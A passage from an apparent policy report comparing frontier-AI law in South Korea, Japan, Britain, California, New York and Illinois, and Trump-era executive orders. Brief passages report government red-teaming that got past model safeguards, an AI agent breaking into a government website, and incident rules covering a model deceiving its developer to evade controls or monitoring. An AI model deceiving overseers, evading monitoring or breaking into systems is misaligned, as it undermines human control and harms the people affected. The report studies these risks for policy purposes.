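The ministry cannot impose even this small fine on a developer simply for breaching its safety duties under Article 32. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine under the Act: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, and ignoring an order from the ministry. For a breach of Article 32, the ministry would first have to investigate, find a violation and order the developer to stop or correct it. It could fine the developer only if the developer disobeyed that order.

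The ministry has also postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry as wanting an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism in that title is fair when applied to the fines. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation is more serious, because a company that defied the order would be openly breaking the law in a country where it has customers. But the order is a remedy for breaches of the Act, so a developer that assessed its risks, filed its report and released a dangerous model anyway would be harder to stop.

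The requirement to have a local representative extends the ministry's reach further, because it gives the ministry someone in the country to receive its questions and orders. It applies to foreign companies with no office in the country if they had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea.

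Korean legislators are still proposing changes to the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the opposition politician Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would resemble the European Commission's power to designate a model below its threshold. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the presidential council on AI strategy decided in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties more than add to them. The council allowed for faster legislation if AI misuse created a real danger to life that existing law could not handle.

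Park lists Peru, Vietnam and Italy among the other countries that have passed AI laws that apply across sectors. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, classifies systems as high, medium or low risk.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, known as the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The Act is mainly about helping the industry. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member, and required the government to adopt a national plan for AI. It has no risk tiers, no compute threshold and no requirement to test a model before release.

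The Act's basic principles list crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as harms AI can cause, and call for transparency in response. The Act does not name catastrophic accidents or loss of control. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

Article 16, the government's main tool, lets officials study cases in which someone's use of AI has violated people's rights, then advise the companies involved and inform the public. Prabhakar and colleagues sum up the approach as guidance, information requests and public disclosure. If a developer's chatbot had helped a criminal gang write malicious software, for example, officials could ask the developer what had happened, recommend better safeguards and publish what they learned. If the developer still did nothing, officials would have to turn to another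 law, such as the criminal code or data protection law.

Persuasion can work on a company that sells to Japanese businesses and fears being named by the government. The government can also change guidance quickly, which helps when nobody knows which safeguards will prove effective. But persuasion works least well on the companies that most need it, because a developer that is reckless, or has no office or large customers in Japan, has little to lose from bad publicity there.

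### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain has no AI statute. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. In a passage quoted by Park, the government promised not to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". A medical regulator can therefore act against an unsafe diagnostic tool, but no particular regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that might help someone design a pathogen.

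Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to fill this gap with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but no bill followed.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a team of technical specialists inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Developers give the institute access to their models, sometimes before release, and it tests whether the models can help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, whether they can act on their own, and whether their safeguards hold. According to its founding document, the institute is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe.

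The UK's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, for example, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings that November. In most cases, both institutes got past the version of the safeguards they tested, which they noted was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. Anthropic was free to release the model regardless of the results.

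Repeated access lets the institute measure progress across companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This is evidence that companies can improve their defences. It also suggests that they cooperate because government specialists find flaws for them without threatening a fine.

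The drawback is that a developer can decline to share a model. It chooses which model to share, when and for how long, and can withdraw if the findings become embarrassing. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

### The argument over a British bill

In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 *Business Quarter* report. Britain will seek that agreement through a proposed "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. Such talks can easily take years, and in the meantime the institute's access will still depend on consent.

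According to a Korean press report, *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯* (진, 2026), Britain has ruled out a law of its own for fear of losing access to the most advanced models. The account of Burnham's remarks supports only the weaker claim that Britain has postponed a bill.

If Britain imposed burdensome rules, an American developer might release its models there late or not at all. The institute might also lose early access to unreleased models, which no company has to provide. Europe's experience suggests otherwise, since most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code and stayed. But Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company would give up less by leaving. A narrow bill that only made the existing tests compulsory would give companies that already take part little reason to leave, because it would add little to their costs.

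### Wording and leverage

A strictly worded law has little effect on a company that the government has no power over. China is the clearest example. Its "filing" requirement sounds milder than South Korea's safety duties but constrains developers far more, because Chinese developers have their staff, offices and main market within the state's reach. If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) considered a domestic model a threat to national security, it could probably stop the company from offering it, even if the standards committee TC260 had not written a test for that threat. The CAC has less power over an American developer with no business in China.

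Of the other three countries, South Korea has the most legal duties, but its leverage is modest. Its threshold so far covers only foreign companies, and its fine would not change their plans. The government also has strong reasons to stay on good terms with those companies. In September 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that a country trying to catch up is in a different position from one in the lead, as 박 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. His ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

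The United States government may have the most direct influence on which AI models Koreans can use. Ha Jung-woo, who runs South Korea's AI strategy council, warned in August that export controls on the best models could return at any time, citing one that the United States had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). South Korea has turned to the British method to learn more about frontier models, and its AI Safety Institute signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in June (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*).

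Japan and Britain impose fewer legal requirements than China and South Korea, so there is less difference between what their texts require and what their governments can enforce. Japan's government can damage a company's reputation. Britain's can learn that a model is dangerous, perhaps before anyone else outside the company, and can warn the developer, the public and other governments. Neither country has an AI law that lets officials order the developer to delay the model.

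Australia's government has recently decided that cooperation is not enough. OpenAI told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and ministers judged that the company had disclosed too little. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, they announced plans in November for a law that would require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers doing business in Australia, and for a new regulator to enforce it. They have not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will take effect.

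## 2024 to 2026: state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature voted to require independent audits and incident reports in August 2024, more than two years before Australia's government announced its plans. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models that keep much of SB 1047's documentation and reporting requirements but drop the provisions that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

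### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. If another company fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, it would have become the responsible developer of the new version. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year. The dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation, so a training run of 10^26 operations could have fallen outside the law once cheaper chips brought its cost below $100 million.

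Before training a model, a developer would have had to set up protections against its theft, including by well-resourced hackers, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive passages removed and show the attorney general the full text on request.

The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Copies on other people's computers did not count, so a company could have published a model's weights and still complied. The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would shut the model down. Before a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied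 on the model.

The bill mainly required developers to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. Courts were to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer would therefore have become easier to sue if its competitors improved their safeguards and it did not.

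A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it internally except to train and test it or to comply with the law. This rule would have barred a company from using a dangerous model in-house to help develop the next one, a practice the EU's AI Act may allow.

From January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, drawn from industry, the open-source community and several fields of expertise, would have approved the state's rules on audits and thresholds.

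SB 1047 would also have placed duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, the figure in President Biden's executive order. If a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access. Unlike Biden's proposed rule for cloud companies, these duties would have covered American customers too.

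If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order. The bill would have voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability to its customers.

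### The case for the bill, the case against it and the veto

Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that turned companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That description is largely accurate, since companies had begun signing the Seoul commitments three months before the vote. But the bill would have changed who judged the risk. The Seoul commitments leave that judgment to each company, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to take the question to court.

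Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Developers had reason to worry about the word "unreasonable", because no accepted test shows when a language model's risk meets that description. A developer would also have had to write its protocol before training, when it knew least about what the model could do.

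The protocol also had to cover changes other people might make to the model, but the drafting on this point was muddled. On a literal reading, a copy that someone else had fine-tuned counted as one of the developer's "derivatives" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If someone spent $1,000 training the safeguards out of a published model, the clause would not have covered the result, although cheap changes like this are the most likely.

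Supporters could answer that American negligence law already expects companies to take reasonable care, and that courts routinely apply this standard to new products. SB 1047 mainly added a power for the state to sue, and to do so before anyone was hurt.

Newsom gave two main objections to the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). First, it might give the public "a false sense of security" because it did not cover small, specialised models. Second, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

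The first objection implies covering more models, while the second implies requiring less of the models already covered. The first is stronger, although it is more a reason to add to the bill than to reject it. The second applies better to hiring software than to pandemics, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made a similar reply in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the state had to either make systems safe during development or restrict what people did with them afterwards, and that it had no way to enforce the restrictions.

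### What the governor's experts recommended

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill and summed up its advice as "trust but verify".

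They found that AI companies were systematically opaque about their practices, including how they acquired data, secured their models and tested them before release. They recommended standards for publishing this information, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also recommended a legal safe harbour for outside researchers, who might otherwise fear being sued for testing a model without the company's permission.

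The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised legislators not to wait for observed harm, since modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries could all justify a rule. It described thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and said the state should be able to change the number and to replace compute with another measure if compute stopped being useful. None of the report's eight principles calls for a ban on dangerous releases or for a shutdown capability.

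### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists Economic Security California Action and Encode among the sponsors. Both groups, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had lamented the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

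SB 53 requires a company to write its own rules, publish them and follow them. It defines a frontier developer as any company that trains, or begins to train, a model above the compute threshold, and a large frontier developer as one that also passes the $500 million revenue test. Legislators dropped SB 1047's cost test. Because the revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a start-up whose sales jumped from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would become "large" only in 2027.

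Only large frontier developers need a framework. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten subjects on which the company must describe its approach. They include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles a model that might get round human oversight inside the company. The statute sets no maximum risk and prescribes no test, so a company that wrote a vague framework would have few specific commitments to violate.

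The company must review the framework every year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected its next model to exceed one of its limits could therefore raise the limit first.

When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include this information in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years.

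**Internal use.** Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public has no right to see these summaries. A company that had made no assessment might have nothing to send, as with the test results that Biden's order required. But it would have trouble reconciling that with its framework, in which it must explain how it assesses such risks.

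**Incidents.** The deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, apply to frontier developers of any size. Ordinary reports go to the same office, and urgent ones to a suitable authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
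- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The condition in the first item leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly kept them, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, because nobody would yet be hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code have five days to report such a theft. The fourth item is more demanding than the first because it requires a report before any injury occurs.

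SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employers may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

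SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could be fined. Smaller developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for a year might have committed one or many.

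SB 53 also differs from SB 1047 in what can trigger a penalty. The earlier bill reserved its percentage-based penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a fine for a missing document. But SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, even if a developer's breach of its framework contributes to many deaths. Victims could still sue under other laws.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass another law to change them.

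### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

In June 2025, the New York State Legislature passed a stronger measure, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" included a company's own use of the model, except for training, testing or legal compliance. The attorney general could seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same sums that SB 1047's formula gives for a $100 million model. A court could also have issued an injunction, which would have given New York a way to stop a release.

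Critics focused on the standard in the ban. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that it would give the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, asked legislators to target specific misuses and enforce existing laws instead.

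The complaint about discretion is overstated, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. But a company deciding whether to release a model next week cannot wait for a judgment, and with $10 million and an injunction at stake, it would have taken the attorney general's opinion very seriously. Targeting misuse instead has the problem Mowshowitz raised, that prosecuting someone who has already released a pathogen is of little help.

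Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the act, still called it a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

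The amendments replaced the whole text of the New York State Legislature's *RAISE Act*. The amended act does not ban releasing or using a dangerous model. It takes its definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word from SB 53, and requires the same framework and transparency reports. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists an injunction among the remedies, but the amended text provides only for civil penalties.

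New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. But New York adopted California's definition of an incident, under which the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt. The June 2025 version of New York's law had counted a theft if it provided evidence of a greater risk.

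New York also created an office dedicated to its law, which California lacks, inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of its costs. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The system is closer to a register of companies than to a licensing scheme, since the statement contains nothing about safety and the act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous.

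The office's power to make rules could matter more, because it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information on what a company did after an incident, without returning to the legislature. New York's final act omits the whistleblower protection and audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The codified *RAISE Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

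### Illinois and the independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches the earlier laws in California and New York. It has California's definitions, framework and whistleblower protections, and New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statements and fines. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

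The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need an Illinois framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not specify whether an auditor may also sell the developer other services, such as consulting, which could give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

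Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, who approved the results and whether it released the model anyway. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were any good or the promise was strict enough. The required audit also does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section.

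The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including the full versions of documents it has published with redactions. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor writes a report that covers the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from the act, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials who ask to see the report are entitled under the act only to a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report.

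The audit's quality will depend heavily on standards that barely exist. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed these over decades for company accounts, but Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. California's bill would have required a state agency to write binding rules for auditors, and Illinois has no equivalent. Checking a company's conduct against its own written promises is the part of the job that auditors can already do reasonably well, which is one argument for the act's narrow scope.

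### What disappeared and what came back

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | Replaced | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
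| Duties on computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

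Legislators in two states voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but the governor of each state got rid of the ban. It required someone to decide, before anything had gone wrong, how much risk was unreasonable, and neither legislature said how to measure that. Under all three enacted laws, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing can release the model if the developer's own framework permits it and the developer publishes an honest summary.

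The reason for dropping the shutdown requirement is less clear. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can usually switch it off already, so the requirement would have added little burden, and Newsom did not specifically object to it in his message. A company may still describe a shutdown procedure in its framework, because the framework has to cover how it responds to critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws requires one.

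Dropping the duties on computing clusters had a clearer drawback. SB 53 relies on developers to recognise that the law covers them and to come forward. If a developer does not, a cloud company would often be the first outsider to notice its very large training run, but none of these laws requires the company to ask what the customer is doing.

Audits fit the newer laws much better than release bans do. These laws require a company to publish a framework and comply with it, so an outside auditor can compare the framework with what the company did, and no official has to set a limit on risk. This is probably why Illinois could bring audits back in 2026, though they will start two years later than California's would have.

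The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer that had published both could therefore owe nothing for a catastrophe, whereas under SB 1047 it could have had to pay damages.

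Similar frontier-model bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. Even without them, developers will have to follow the strictest state rule in each area, because a widely used chatbot operates in every state. From January 2027, the deadline for reporting an incident will in practice be 72 hours, even though California allows longer. An Illinois audit will also help California, because both states require frameworks on the same ten subjects and a company is likely to write one document for both. If the auditor reports a material breach, California's attorney general can read about it on the company's website.

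Federal law could displace all of these state laws, as the Trump administration and some members of Congress would like. Even if it doesn't, each state has a way to accept compliance with federal rules instead. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its entire act by complying with a federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

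## 2025 to 2026: federal executive orders under President Trump

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It directed agencies to identify actions they had taken under Biden's order that might hold back American AI companies, and to suspend or undo them. It placed no duties on developers. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the order also commissioned an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

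The plan was mostly about removing rules and building data centres, but two of its ideas grew into later policy. The first was for CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second was to withhold federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws.

### The order against state laws

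Trump took up the second idea in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 is an obvious candidate under the disclosure criterion because it works almost entirely through disclosure.

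An executive order cannot repeal a state statute or excuse a company from obeying one. The task force has to persuade a judge, and its main arguments against a law like SB 53 are not especially strong. One is that the states are regulating commerce beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California enforce a pig welfare law whose costs fell mostly on farms in other states. Another is that existing federal regulations displace the state laws, but hardly any covered frontier models.

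Trump tried to fill that gap by telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts such laws. But Congress had telephone companies in mind when it gave the FCC its powers, and dishonest sellers in mind when it gave the FTC its powers.

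The administration has more leverage through funding. States whose laws appear on Commerce's list would lose part of their funding under a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider attaching a similar condition to their grants. A state that already had an AI law could keep it but would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. This leverage is limited because Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and an agency can add its own conditions only if a statute allows it.

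Under the order, the White House was to recommend a law to Congress that would leave child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI to the states. These exemptions apply only to the recommended law, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Catastrophic risk is not among the exemptions.

The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department has since intervened in a suit that Elon Musk's xAI brought against that law. A ruling about discrimination would not affect SB 53, which covers frontier models, but a ruling that Colorado had regulated beyond its borders would be more of a threat. States have continued to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois enacted its audit law the following July.

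The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking it to preempt state laws, which the order could not do. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, a post on a commentator's blog (Tree of Woe, 2026), contrasts the four-page document with the 23-page original plan. The recommendations covered dangerous models only briefly. The Congressional Research Service quotes one to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

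### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. They could use it to repair their systems before criminals had anything comparable. The administration had treated AI safety mainly as an excuse for regulation, but its security agencies understood this danger, and it applied to the government's own computers. A private company was also deciding who would get this defence first.

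Officials drafted an executive order in response, and the White House withdrew it on 21 May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the leaked draft. The objection was therefore probably to a detail, most likely how long the government would have a model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order sets the period at 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

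The final text, Executive Order 14409, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that would work roughly as follows for a developer with a promising new model:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess its hacking abilities on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides.
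2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. In effect, it adopts the method Anthropic used to release Mythos and adds an earlier stage for the government.

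Defining a covered model by its capabilities avoids a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss small models with dangerous skills. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the test and for foreign governments to learn what American officials fear. But companies can no longer use a short calculation to tell whether the rules apply to them, and outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has chosen a sensible threshold.

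The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. The NSA would have no grounds under the order to designate a model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from safety, meaning giving models acceptable values, to security against outside attack.

Other provisions address the flaws that such models find. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, so that organizations such as rural hospitals learn of flaws before attackers exploit them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not requested money for this, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities would attract attackers.

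Trump's order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits only how officials may read that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

### Eighteen days of export controls

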